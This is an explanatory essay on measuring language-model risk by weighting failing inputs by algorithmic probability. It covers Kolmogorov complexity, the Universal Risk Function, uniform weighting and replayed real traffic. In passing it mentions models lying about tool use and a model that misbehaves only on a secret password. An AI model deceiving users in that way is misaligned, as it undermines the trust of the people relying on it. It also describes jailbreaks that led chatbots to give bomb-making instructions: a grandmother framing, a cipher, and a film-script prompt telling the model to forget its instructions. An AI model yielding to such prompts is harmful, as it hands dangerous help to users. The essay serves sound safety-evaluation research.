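# Weighting model failures by the algorithmic probability of the inputs that trigger them

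## Expected risk and algorithmic probability: the background

A large language model responds acceptably to most inputs and harmfully to some. Developers test for the harmful cases, and eventually someone wants a single number for how risky the model is. That number depends on how much weight each input gets. A model may fail on a phrase that thousands of people type every day and also on a line of gibberish that nobody will ever type, and test results alone do not determine how to weigh one failure against the other. One proposal weights each input by its simplicity, as defined in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of shortest descriptions.

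### One model, several risk figures

An input, for this purpose, is everything the user's side sends to the model, whether one prompt or all the user turns of a conversation. A fixed judge, human or automatic, gives each input x a harm score h(x) between 0 and 1 for what the model does in response. Where the model's replies vary from run to run, h(x) is the average score. A failure is an input whose score lies above a set threshold. The expected risk of the model is then the sum over all inputs of weight times harm score:

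R = Σ w(x) · h(x)

The weights w(x) are non-negative and add up to 1, or in some cases to a little less.

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write risk as a longer sum with four factors: the probability of each type of user, the probability that such a user holds a given conversation, the probability of each output in that conversation, and the harm of that output. If the output depends on the user only through the conversation, this reduces to the shorter sum, because summing over user types turns the first two factors into a weight for each conversation and summing over outputs turns the last two into a harm score. They consider the full sum infeasible to compute in practice. Nobody can list all the possible users and conversations, data on them are hard to get and may be biased, and the probabilities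 may change over time. Anyone who wants a risk figure therefore has to choose weights some other way or do without them.

Expected risk depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose a model has a harm score of 1 on one input and 0 on another. If the first input has weight 0.9 and the second 0.1, the expected risk is 0.9. If the weights are swapped, it is 0.1, even though the model is the same. In general, weights that add up to 1 can be chosen to give any expected risk between the model's lowest harm score and its highest. The worst-case risk is the highest harm score on any allowed input, so it doesn't depend on the weights.

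### Complexity and algorithmic probability

We measure simplicity relative to a fixed computer, the reference machine U, which runs binary programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and then halt. A string with a pattern has a program much shorter than itself. For instance, a program that prints a million zeros needs to contain only the number "one million" and an instruction to print that many zeros.

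The programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate this with a code that assigns the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 to the numbers 1 to 4. A reader can decode 0111100 from left to right as 1, 4, 2, 1 without separators, because the end of each codeword is recognisable as soon as it arrives.

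The prefix-free condition lets program lengths determine probabilities. Suppose the machine reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. The flips spell out a particular program p of length |p| with probability 2^(−|p|). *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) explains that a prefix-free machine stops reading at the end of a complete program. A series of flips can therefore begin with at most one program, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality. In the four-number code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Without the prefix-free condition, the sum could be infinite, because if every string were a program, the 2^n strings of length n would add 1 to the sum for every n.

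Algorithmic probability, m(x), is the chance that the machine prints x when coin flips supply its program:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that print x

Some series of coin flips start computations that never halt, so the values of m(x) add up to less than 1. This isn't a problem for a risk calculation, which can treat the missing probability as the chance that no input arrives and give that outcome a harm score of 0.

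Most strings are not simple. For any x there is a program that contains x literally and prints it, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the bound |x| + 2 log|x| plus a constant, where all logarithms are to base 2 and the 2 log|x| term covers the bits needed to mark where x ends. Few strings have a complexity far below their length, because there are few short programs. Among strings of n bits, the fraction with complexity m or less is at most 2^(m−n), so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A string of n zeros is an exception, with a complexity of about log n + 2 log log n.

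Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, motivate the measure with a string of a hundred 1s. Under fair coin flips, the string has probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect that a simple process produced it. Algorithmic probability quantifies that suspicion. The bound for n zeros also holds for n ones, so m gives the string a weight of about one in 4,000, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

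When the input is a conversation, the user's later turns respond to the model's replies, and a description of those turns may take the replies as given. The conditional complexity K(x | y) covers this case. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x (the user's turns) when the machine can also read y (the model's replies) on a separate tape. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates the main theorem below both with and without y, and the proofs barely differ.

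Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities for prediction on the lengths of the inputs that a universal machine needs to produce a sequence. He acknowledged that the paper had few rigorous results. According to Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, the complexity measure was a by-product of this work. Kolmogorov arrived at it independently, as a measure of the information and randomness in a single object. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, credits both men with the invariance theorem. Levin supplied much of the rigour. He proved that m is the largest distribution of its kind. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits him with the coding theorem of 1974, and credits him, Gács and Chaitin with the prefix-free version of complexity.

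### The invariance, coding and dominance theorems

K(x) depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V (machines that can simulate every other machine), there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits for every x.

Shen compares the proof to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. The shortest program for x on machine V, preceded by a program that makes U simulate V, runs on U and prints x. The combined program is longer than the original only by the length of the simulator, which is the same for every x. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same argument with two programming languages, where the constant is roughly the size of a compiler from one to the other.

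The invariance theorem constrains the overall pattern of complexities across many strings, but it implies very little about any single string. A difference of c bits in complexity changes a string's weight by a factor of 2^c, so a 30-bit disagreement between machines changes the weight by a factor of about a billion. Gács also points out that every string has complexity zero on some optimal machine. That remark concerns the older version of complexity, without the prefix-free condition, but in the prefix-free version any chosen string has a complexity of at most one bit on some universal machine. Such a machine can be built from an existing universal machine by having the program 0 print the string and a leading 1 pass the rest of the program to the original machine.

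The coding theorem connects the two quantities. It states that

K(x) = −log m(x) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an error that never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever x is. Equivalently, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Half of this is immediate. The shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum that defines m(x), and it contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large.

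The other half is harder to prove, because x might have no short program but so many long ones that m(x) is large. The proof rules this out by constructing a short program. If m(x) were known, a standard method from coding theory would give x a codeword of about −log m(x) bits. No program can compute m, but a program can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a string's total whenever a program p prints that string and halts. Shen's construction assigns x a new, shorter codeword each time its total passes another power of two. The abandoned codewords waste only a constant factor of the available space, because each codeword for x takes up at least twice as much space as the previous one. A decoder can replay this process, so the last codeword serves as a program for x, and K(x) exceeds −log m(x) by at most a constant.

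Because of this theorem, "weight by simplicity" can mean weighting by m(x) or by 2^(−K(x)). Expected risk under either weighting is universal risk, and the two versions differ by at most a constant factor.

Dominance is the property that sets these weights apart from others. Let P be any computable distribution over inputs, meaning that some program can calculate P(x) to any desired precision, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Then for every x,

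P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P)+O(1)) · m(x)

The factor in front of m(x) is the dominance constant. The proof uses the coin-flip definition. With probability 2^(−K(P)), the first flips spell out the shortest program for P. A fixed routine of constant length can then use the remaining flips to draw an input from P. This is one way for the machine to print x, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(P)−O(1)) times P(x). Shen describes the same idea as picking a machine at random and running it.

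Hutter and colleagues give the constant as 2^(−K(P)) in their entry. The minus sign must be a mistake, because summing both sides of the inequality over all x would then give 1 ≤ 2^(−K(P)), which is false for any distribution that takes at least one bit to describe. Grünwald and Vitányi give the correct sign.

In Grünwald and Vitányi's view, the theorem covers every distribution with computable parameters that anyone has named or could conceivably care about. It also covers a frequency table from a company's chat logs, since a program can contain the table. But K(P) may then be as large as the compressed table, and the dominance constant grows exponentially with K(P).

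Uniform weights lack this property. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, a study of search algorithms, list dominance among the reasons to prefer the universal distribution. They also observe that a uniform distribution puts the vast majority of its weight on nearly random objects. For example, a uniform distribution over 100-bit strings gives the string of a hundred 1s around 10^26 times less weight than the universal distribution does, and this factor grows exponentially with the length of the string.

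Dominance also gives only a lower bound on m(x). When P is simple, m(x) can never fall far below P(x), but it can be far above it, because P may give a simple input very low probability. Such inputs can be numerous, but Gács gives a bound on how often they occur. If users' inputs follow P, the probability of drawing one whose simplicity weight 2^(−K(x)) exceeds P(x) by a factor of more than 2^k is less than 2^(−k). This holds because the average of 2^(−K(x))/P(x) over draws from P is at most the sum of all the simplicity weights, which is at most 1.

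### Three failures and four scores

An invented example shows how much the weightings can differ. Suppose a model fails on three inputs, each with a harm score of 1, and has a harm score of 0 on everything else. The first failure is a common English phrase of 25 characters. The second is a four-letter word and a trailing space, repeated ten thousand times. The third is a random-looking string of 40 characters. The figures in the table are illustrative.

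| Failure | Length in characters | Complexity in bits | Frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 25 | 45 | 1 in 10,000 inputs |
| Repeated word | 50,000 | 40 | 1 in 100 million inputs |
| Random-looking string | 40 | 270 | never |

The complexities assume a reference machine with some English built in. The phrase takes 1.8 bits per character, or 45 in total. The repeated word takes 12 bits to pick the word from a list of 4,096, about 22 bits to encode the number 10,000 in a prefix-free code that Grünwald and Vitányi describe, and 6 bits for the instruction to repeat. The random-looking string has no pattern to exploit, so each of its characters, one of 95 on a keyboard, takes about 6.6 bits. That comes to 263 bits, plus a few more to mark the string as literal text and give its length.

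Uniform weights need a cap on input length, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many strings. With a cap of 50,000 characters, there are about 10^98,886 possible inputs. The simplicity weight of an input x is 2^(−K(x)), and the frequency column gives the weights for measured usage. The same model's scores under these three weightings are as follows.

| Weights | Risk figure | Where the figure comes from |
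|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 3 in 10^98,886 | a third from each failure |
| Measured usage | about 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% from the common phrase |
| Simplicity | about 9.4 × 10^(−13) | 97% from the repeated word, 3% from the phrase |
| None (worst case) | 1 | any one of the failures is enough |

The absolute sizes of these figures are not comparable with one another. The simplicity figure is useful for comparing models or failures under the same weights and the same reference machine, but its tiny value is not an estimate of how often harm will occur.

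The repeated word is the simplest of the three inputs, but it is also by far the longest and is rarely typed. The random-looking string is the next longest, and the phrase is the shortest. People type the phrase far more often than the other two, and the random-looking string least often. A simple input is therefore not necessarily short or common.

The weights also affect which repair looks worthwhile. Fixing the phrase reduces measured-usage risk by a factor of ten thousand and simplicity-weighted risk by 3%. If the developer fixes the repeated word instead, simplicity-weighted risk drops by a factor of 33 and measured-usage risk hardly changes. Fixing the random-looking string makes no visible difference to either. Worst-case risk stays at 1 until all three failures are fixed.

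Dominance holds in the example, but only with a large constant. Measured usage gives the phrase a weight of 1 in 10,000, which is about 3.5 billion times 2^(−45). The dominance constant for measured usage must be at least of that order, so K(P) must be at least about 32 bits, give or take the constant in the theorem. The bits are needed because a distribution that favours one phrase so strongly contains information about which phrase people like, and any program that computes the distribution must contain that information too.

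A longer input can also be less complex than a shorter one in less artificial cases. Burden and colleagues, who propose judging a model by the complexity of the conversations that lead it to harmful output, compare several conversations that all end in bomb-making instructions. In one, the user sends 128 bits of cipher-like characters. In another, the user claims to be in danger and asks for a bomb for self-defence, in ordinary English that takes up 504 bits. The file compressor zlib gives 128 bits for the cipher and 408 for the plain request, but estimates from language models reverse the order. The estimates from LLaMA-2, a model with seven billion parameters, are 134 for the cipher and 115 for the plain request, while those from the older GPT-2 are 108 and 103. If those estimates are in bits, the plain request has about half a million times the weight of the cipher under LLaMA-2, but only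 32 times under GPT-2.

The invented example is just as sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Only five bits separate the phrase from the repeated word, and a machine with a stock of popular phrases built in might print the phrase from a 15-bit program. The phrase would then have some 33 million times the weight of the repeated word, reversing the simplicity ranking of the two failures. The random-looking string needs over 220 more bits than either of the others, and a machine could close that gap only if it had practically the whole string built in.

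## The case for weighting failures by simplicity

Burden and colleagues propose simplicity weights because the full risk sum, with its separate probabilities for users, conversations and outputs, is infeasible to calculate. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so better records of who uses a model would not solve the problem. A keyboard with 95 characters allows about 10^198 different messages of 100 characters, and adding a second message of the same length squares that number. A developer also cannot shorten the calculation by considering only malicious users, because other users may cause harm unintentionally.

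They ask instead how much effort a user must make to get harmful output. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, codenamed Sydney. The conversation began normally, but after a series of probing questions the chatbot produced fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation. Other users got similar content with far less effort through the "Grandma jailbreak", in which they presented their request as innocent help for a grandmother. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards.) A test of single prompts would miss what happened to Roose, so the measure has to cover whole conversations.

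### Conversational length and complexity

A conversation alternates between user turns u₁, u₂, … and model replies m₁, m₂, …, starting with the user. Its conversational length is the total length of the user's turns, excluding the model's replies, measured in bits, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). For example, if a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?", the conversational length is 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character.

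The minimum conversational length of an output is the length of the shortest series of user turns that gets the model to produce it. The output may be a set of replies spread over the conversation, such as answers that together let the user build a bomb.

Conversational complexity replaces length with Kolmogorov complexity and takes the user, U, as the reference machine:

CC = K_U(u₁) + K_U(u₂ | u₁, m₁) + K_U(u₃ | u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂) + …

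Each term is the length of the shortest description from which the user could produce the next turn, given the conversation so far. The question about population needs only a short description after a reply about Paris, because the reply supplies the topic. The length also depends on what the user knows. A chemist can recall the name of a reagent from a brief hint, while someone else would need it spelled out. This is partly an analogy, since people don't run binary programs. Burden and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in for a standard user in their calculations.

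The minimum conversational complexity (MCC) of an output is the lowest complexity of any conversation that produces it. The least complex conversation may not be the shortest. Besides the cipher and the plain request for a bomb described earlier, Burden and colleagues give a third conversation that produces the instructions, in which the user tells the model to forget its instructions and write scenes for a film about a chemistry professor who makes a bomb at home. That prompt is 2,224 bits long, and its complexity under LLaMA-2 is 352. If only these three conversations produced the bomb instructions, the cipher would set the minimum length, and the plain request would set the minimum complexity under LLaMA-2. The plain request worries Burden and colleagues most, because it takes almost no effort and could easily come up in real use. An ordinary user would need special knowledge or tools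 to write the cipher.

Both minimum measures are forms of Kolmogorov complexity. For minimum length, the chatbot is the reference machine, the user's turns are the program, and the harmful output is what the program prints. Minimum complexity adds the user as a second machine before the chatbot. A short description leads the user to produce the turns, which lead the chatbot to produce the output. Burden and colleagues call this a second-order Kolmogorov complexity.

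To use these measures for risk, they assume that short conversations and simple inputs take the user less effort. They concede that the assumption about simplicity fits less well for people skilled at writing complex prompts, but think both assumptions are reasonable for the average user. Long inputs also aren't always complex. "Many-shot jailbreaking", which exploits the large amount of text that newer models can read at once, uses very long inputs whose individual parts are fairly simple.

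### The Universal Risk Function

The Universal Risk Function gives every conversation C a weight that depends on its complexity:

Risk(U, M) = Σ 2^(−CC(C)) · Harm(C)

The sum runs over all possible conversations between user U and model M.

The formula needs another factor if the model's replies vary from run to run. The same user turns can then lead to many different conversations, and the sum would count the weight of those turns once for each conversation. Multiplying each term by the probability that the model gives the replies in that conversation corrects this.

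Burden and colleagues also suggest using 2^(−MCC) for the simplest harmful conversation as a proxy for the whole sum. In their estimates from red-team transcripts (conversations in which testers tried to provoke harm), that conversation accounts for between 23% and 93% of the total, depending on the model. The proxy is less accurate when many other failures are only slightly more complex than the simplest one. For example, thirty-two equally harmful failures, each five bits more complex, together weigh as much as the simplest.

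The idea has a precedent in research on testing machine intelligence. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) proposes weighting test tasks by a function of their difficulty, which depends on the complexity of an acceptable solution, as an alternative to a universal distribution over tasks. Getting a harmful output from a chatbot can also be viewed as a task, with the user's turns as the solution and minimum conversational complexity as the measure of difficulty. The Universal Risk Function uses a universal distribution over these solutions rather than over tasks.

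An early version of the preprint presented the formula only as a way to give easy failures more weight. A revision kept the formula unchanged but added the claim that it is an upper bound on overall risk, and an appendix on its limitations. Burden and colleagues published the article in *EPJ Data Science* in November 2025. It has the same abstract as the preprint, which doesn't mention the upper bound, and its keywords include "Universal Risk Function".

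### From dominance to a bound on risk

The upper bound follows from dominance in three steps. Let P be the distribution of inputs that some population of users sends. If P is computable, dominance gives a constant c such that, for every x,

P(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x))

The harm score h(x) is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality:

P(x) · h(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)) · h(x)

Now add up both sides over all inputs. Since c is the same for every input, it can move outside the sum:

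Σ P(x) · h(x) ≤ c · Σ 2^(−K(x)) · h(x)

The left side is the expected risk for this population, and the right side is c times universal risk. The argument makes no assumption about which inputs cause failures or how many do. It also applies to a slightly broader class than computable populations. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that 2^(−K(x)) dominates every distribution whose values a program can approximate from below, even if no program can compute how close the approximation is.

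Universal risk doesn't depend on P, so the same value bounds the risk for every such population, and only the constant differs. The bound also extends to the mix of user types in the full risk sum. Suppose 90% of users are ordinary people, whose inputs have dominance constant c₁, and 10% are attackers, whose inputs have constant c₂. Averaging the two inequalities gives a bound for the mixed population with constant 0.9c₁ + 0.1c₂. If the mix changes after release, the constant may change but universal risk stays the same.

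A different construction of algorithmic probability makes the result more intuitive. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* lists all the distributions P₁, P₂, … that a program can approximate from below and mixes them with positive weights α₁, α₂, … that add up to at most 1. The mixture, Σ αⱼ · Pⱼ(x), equals m(x) up to a constant factor. Using it to weight the harm scores gives

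universal risk = Σ αⱼ · (expected risk under Pⱼ)

Universal risk is therefore a weighted average over every population on the list (though the weights may sum to less than one), and simple populations can be given the largest weights. No single term can exceed the total, so the expected risk under Pⱼ is at most universal risk divided by αⱼ, which is the same guarantee with 1/αⱼ as the constant. A developer who adopts universal risk in effect holds a prior belief about who will use the model, in which populations with short descriptions are the most likely.

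The guarantee holds only if the harm score is the same for every population. An answer about growing bacteria may be harmless when a laboratory technician reads it and dangerous when a poisoner does. The bound covers differences in what people type, but a judge who scores only the model's reply will miss differences in how people use it.

Burden and colleagues correctly state that actual expected risk is at most the constant c times their function. But they also call the function itself an upper bound and a "conservative overestimation of the true risk". This does not follow, because c is always greater than 1 and can be enormous. It exceeds 1 because the simplicity weights add up to less than 1, while the probabilities in P add up to 1.

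In the invented example with three failures, measured-usage risk is 1 in 10,000, about a hundred million times the universal risk of 9.4 × 10^(−13). The common phrase alone requires a dominance constant of at least 3.5 billion. If that constant is also large enough for every other input, measured-usage risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.0033, which is 33 times its actual value. Fixing the repeated word lowers this limit to 0.0001, the actual risk, but makes almost no difference to users. Reducing universal risk lowers the limit for every population but may not reduce a given population's actual risk.

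The definition of conversational complexity adds up a separate description for each turn, which causes a problem for long conversations. On a prefix-free machine, every program has at least one bit, so a user who types "go on" a thousand times has a conversational complexity of at least 1,000 bits, and the conversation's weight is at most 2^(−1000). But if everyone in a population types only "go on" and stops after n turns with probability proportional to 1/n², that conversation occurs about six times in ten million. No constant factor can make up the difference for every n. Describing the user's whole side with a single program that reads each reply as it arrives avoids the problem, because "type 'go on' a thousand times" is a short description. The appendix to the preprint writes the formula with the complexity of the user's whole side, and the guarantee should be read that way.

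Dominance also requires the reference machine to be universal. A patient person with unlimited paper would qualify, because they could carry out any program by hand, but a language model that only assigns probabilities to text does not. If its probabilities replace 2^(−K(x)), the guarantee covers only populations in which the language model never assigns an input a probability far below its actual probability.

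### A bound for each input

Universal risk also limits the harm score of every individual input. Burden and colleagues do not derive this limit, but it follows directly from the definition. Universal risk is a sum of terms that are never negative, so no term can be larger than the sum:

2^(−K(x)) · h(x) ≤ universal risk

Multiplying both sides by 2^(K(x)) gives

h(x) ≤ 2^(K(x)) × universal risk

This bound doesn't depend on a population or a dominance constant. In the invented example, it limits the harm score to about one in a million for any input with a complexity of 20 bits, and to about one in a thousand at 30 bits. The simplest failure in the example has a complexity of 40 bits, where the limit is slightly above 1 and so rules nothing out.

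A developer can also work backwards from a target. Reducing universal risk to 0.5 × 2^(−50), or about 4.4 × 10^(−16), is enough to ensure that no input of up to 50 bits has a harm score above 0.5. Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that universal risk is this low, because it gives only part of the sum. That part is a lower bound on universal risk, and both guarantees need an upper bound.

### Why simple failures might deserve more weight

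Apart from the guarantee, one argument for the weighting is that people are likely to find failures triggered by simple inputs first. Burden and colleagues describe the simplest harmful conversations as easy for malicious users to find, and suggest that developers use complexity and potential harm to decide which failures to fix first.

The link between simplicity and ease of discovery can be made exact for an idealised searcher. Since the simplicity weights add up to at most 1, at most 2^k inputs can have a complexity of k bits or less. Someone who tried inputs in order of complexity would therefore reach any k-bit failure within 2^k attempts, which is about a million for a 20-bit failure and about 10^18 for a 60-bit one. Someone who drew inputs at random according to the simplicity weights would need 2^k attempts on average to hit a particular k-bit input. For this random searcher, universal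 risk is the average harm per attempt. Real attackers may search quite differently, for instance by making small changes to a jailbreak that already works.

The weighting also requires no data on what users want. Few people say that they intend to misuse a chatbot, and Burden and colleagues present their function as a way to quantify risk without estimating how many people have that intention. But the choice of reference machine brings back some of the uncertainty about users. Choosing a machine with popular phrases built in, for example, means guessing what people type. That guess is hard to avoid if the machine is supposed to represent the user, as it is in the definition of conversational complexity.

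Timing is a further advantage. A developer has no usage logs for a model before its release, and logs from an earlier model may reflect what that model could do. Simplicity weights for single prompts depend only on the prompt and the reference machine. Two models can therefore face the same prompts with the same weights before anyone has used either of them. (In longer conversations the weights depend partly on the replies, so they can differ between models.)

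Weights that ignore usage also don't change when usage does. Suppose a jailbreak with a complexity of 300 bits becomes popular on a forum. On a fixed reference machine, its complexity stays at 300 bits and its weight stays negligible. If the user is the reference machine, its complexity falls sharply for everyone who has seen it, because "the one from the forum" is now enough to describe it. The paper's definition can therefore handle this case, but only if someone tracks what users have read, so data about users is needed again.

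### The authors' reservations

Burden and colleagues list several limitations of their estimates. LLaMA-2, their substitute for a human user, may not judge complexity as people do, and they let it read only 2,000 tokens of a conversation at a time. Its probabilities may fail to capture some aspects of algorithmic complexity. In limited pilot tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 gave results similar to LLaMA-2's. The study covers only English and reduces many kinds of harm to a few levels. They also warn that a measure based on the form of the text may miss important features of its meaning.

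In their appendix, they raise a more basic doubt about the function, which they say assumes that the probability of an input is proportional to 2^(−K(x)), so that inputs become exponentially rarer as they become more complex. Real inputs may not follow this pattern, and people may write complex inputs on purpose to test what a model can do or to get around its safeguards. The function would then underestimate the risk from complex inputs and overestimate the risk from simple ones. One of the three later worked on a much larger study of real conversations. That study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), found that jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversations.

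The upper bound does not need this assumption, because dominance allows P(x) to be far smaller than the simplicity weight. The assumption matters when someone uses universal risk to estimate actual risk or to infer which of two models will do more harm.

No computable population can satisfy the assumption, even approximately. Take any computable distribution P. For each number n, let a program search through all strings in a fixed order until it finds one with a probability below 2^(−n), and call that string xₙ. The search always succeeds, because at most 2^n strings can have a probability of 2^(−n) or more. The program for P, the search routine and the number n are enough to describe xₙ. Only the description of n grows, and it takes about log n + 2 log log n bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 17 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the rest, while the probability of the string is below 10^(−301).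 The ratio of xₙ's simplicity weight to its probability grows without limit as n increases. Every computable population therefore has simple inputs that its members almost never type, and a failure on one of them can dominate universal risk while hardly ever harming anyone.

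## The case for uniform weights and the case for measured usage

A developer who doubts that simpler inputs should get more weight could instead weight all inputs equally, or weight each one by how often people send it.

### Uniform weights and random testing

Uniform weights require no assumptions about users. Once testers agree on an alphabet and a maximum length, anyone with a random number generator can draw inputs from the uniform distribution, and a second laboratory can repeat the test exactly by starting its generator from the same seed. Testers don't have to read private conversations or agree on a reference machine. Uniform risk is also easy to interpret because it is the average harm score over all allowed inputs. If the judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, it is the fraction of those inputs on which the model fails.

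Software testers have used random inputs for decades. Around 1990, Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to the standard utility programs of several versions of Unix, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Testers who write their own inputs tend to try the ones they already suspect will cause trouble, a bias that random characters avoid. Random characters also suit programs like these because many of the faults are in how the programs handle malformed input, which a random generator produces often.

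Most failures that worry the developers of language models occur on meaningful text, and uniform sampling almost never produces any. A counting argument shows why. Suppose that a string of n bits can be compressed by c bits, so that it has a description of at most n − c bits. There is one binary string of length 0, and there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on. The number of possible descriptions is therefore

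1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c) = 2^(n−c+1) − 1

Each description yields at most one string, and there are 2^n strings of length n. The fraction that can be compressed by c bits or more is therefore less than 2^(1−c). This holds for any method of description, in any language and on any machine. (For prefix-free programs, the Kraft inequality halves the bound, which gives the figure of one in a thousand for ten bits in the background section.)

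A uniformly random prompt of 200 keyboard characters takes about 1,314 bits to write down, since each of the 95 possible characters carries about 6.57 bits. At 1.8 bits per character, the rate assumed earlier for the common phrase, 200 characters of English take 360 bits. English prompts are therefore compressible by about 954 bits, and fewer than one string in 10^286 is that compressible. A tester who drew a billion uniformly random prompts per second for the age of the universe would have a chance of less than 10^(−260) of drawing even one such string. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate for English. At 4 bits per character, which is well above the true rate, the fraction is still only about 10^(−154).

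Drawing random tokens instead of random characters helps little. If 200 characters of English make about 45 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random sequence of 45 tokens takes about 747 bits to write down. The fraction of such sequences that are as compressible as English is then below 10^(−116).

Uniform risk is therefore a model's failure rate on gibberish. A model that gave bomb-making instructions in reply to every English prompt of this length could have almost the same uniform risk as one that never did. Uniform risk may still help a developer who wants to know whether strange characters can crash a service or make a model produce nonsense.

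Many benchmark scores apply uniform weights only to a chosen list of inputs. An attack success rate, for example, usually gives every prompt on a list the same weight and every other input a weight of zero. The prompts on the list are meaningful, so gibberish no longer dominates the score. But the score now depends on which prompts people chose, so it loses the main advantage of weighting all inputs equally, which is that nobody has to decide which inputs matter.

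### What uniformity implies about searching for failures

Uniformity can also describe a tester's beliefs about the model. Suppose a tester has found several failures and wants to know where to look for the next one. Everitt and colleagues study a general version of this problem, in which an unknown function assigns a value to each point in a finite set and an optimiser examines one new point at a time in search of the highest value. This setup translates directly to language models if the points are inputs, the values are harm scores, and the optimiser is a red-teaming strategy, although Everitt and colleagues do not apply their results this way.

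The argument starts from Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem. If all functions are equally probable, every optimiser performs the same on average as examining points at random. Moving towards higher values finds the maximum no faster, on average, than moving towards lower ones, because under the uniform distribution the value at an unexamined point is independent of every value seen so far. If a tester assumed this distribution, seeing ten variants of a jailbreak succeed would give them no reason to expect the eleventh to succeed.

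Igel and Toussaint later showed that the theorem holds if and only if two functions are equally probable whenever each value occurs as often in one as in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this condition to show that the universal distribution, which gives simple functions more probability, offers a free lunch once the set of points is large enough.

The proof compares functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. But N points give N such functions, and there are too few short programs to describe them all, so at least one function must have a complexity of log N − 1 bits or more. When N is large, this function is more complex than the first and so has a different probability, even though each takes the value 1 exactly once. This violates the condition for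 the no-free-lunch theorem. A further proof shows that some optimisers also have an advantage on the most natural measure, the number of points they examine before finding the maximum.

The advantage is small. For any computable optimiser, a short additional program can simulate it on every possible function and print the one it does worst on. That function is simple, because the optimiser's program and the search routine are enough to describe it. It therefore keeps a fixed share of the universal distribution however large the set of points becomes, so the optimiser's average search time must grow in proportion to the size of the set. The proportion may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues mention 2^(−100) for an optimiser that takes 100 bits to describe, and warn against reading too much into the result.

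The limit on search time also holds for strategies that no program can carry out. The proof uses the same functions with a single 1, called needles in a haystack. Describing such a function takes only about log N bits, enough to specify the needle's position. Yet when every position is equally likely, finding the needle takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about half a million for a set of a million inputs. Since the universal distribution dominates this uniform distribution over needles, its average search time must also grow in proportion to N. A model that misbehaves only when it receives one secret password presents the same search problem.

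These results concern probabilities for whole functions (here, whole models), not weights for inputs, so they do not show that failures on simple inputs deserve more weight. But they weaken the claim that uniformity is a neutral way to express ignorance, because a tester who considered all patterns of failure equally likely could learn nothing about untested inputs from any number of tests. Red-teamers assume that failures have some structure when they modify a jailbreak that worked.

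### Replaying real conversations

Measured usage weights each input by its share of actual traffic. Expected risk is then the average harm per input in actual use, provided that future inputs resemble past ones. Developers can also check this figure after release, but not uniform or universal risk, because neither predicts what happens to users.

The most detailed test of this approach is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which OpenAI published in June 2026. The paper uses a five-step procedure to replay past conversations through an unreleased model.

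1. They draw user messages at random from recent traffic with an older model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.
4. The researchers fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour, and its frequency among the replies becomes the forecast.
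5. After release, they apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare the results.

The method samples individual messages, so a conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. The replayed text also contains the older model's replies, so the new model continues a conversation that the older model began.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from between August 2025 and March 2026. A grader based on GPT-5 checked them for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and emotional reliance, and nine mostly concern dishonest behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

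The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing method, which tests each new model on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Selecting prompts this way gives them very different weights from ordinary traffic. In the nine categories that both methods cover, a new model's rate of misbehaviour differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying ordinary traffic predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

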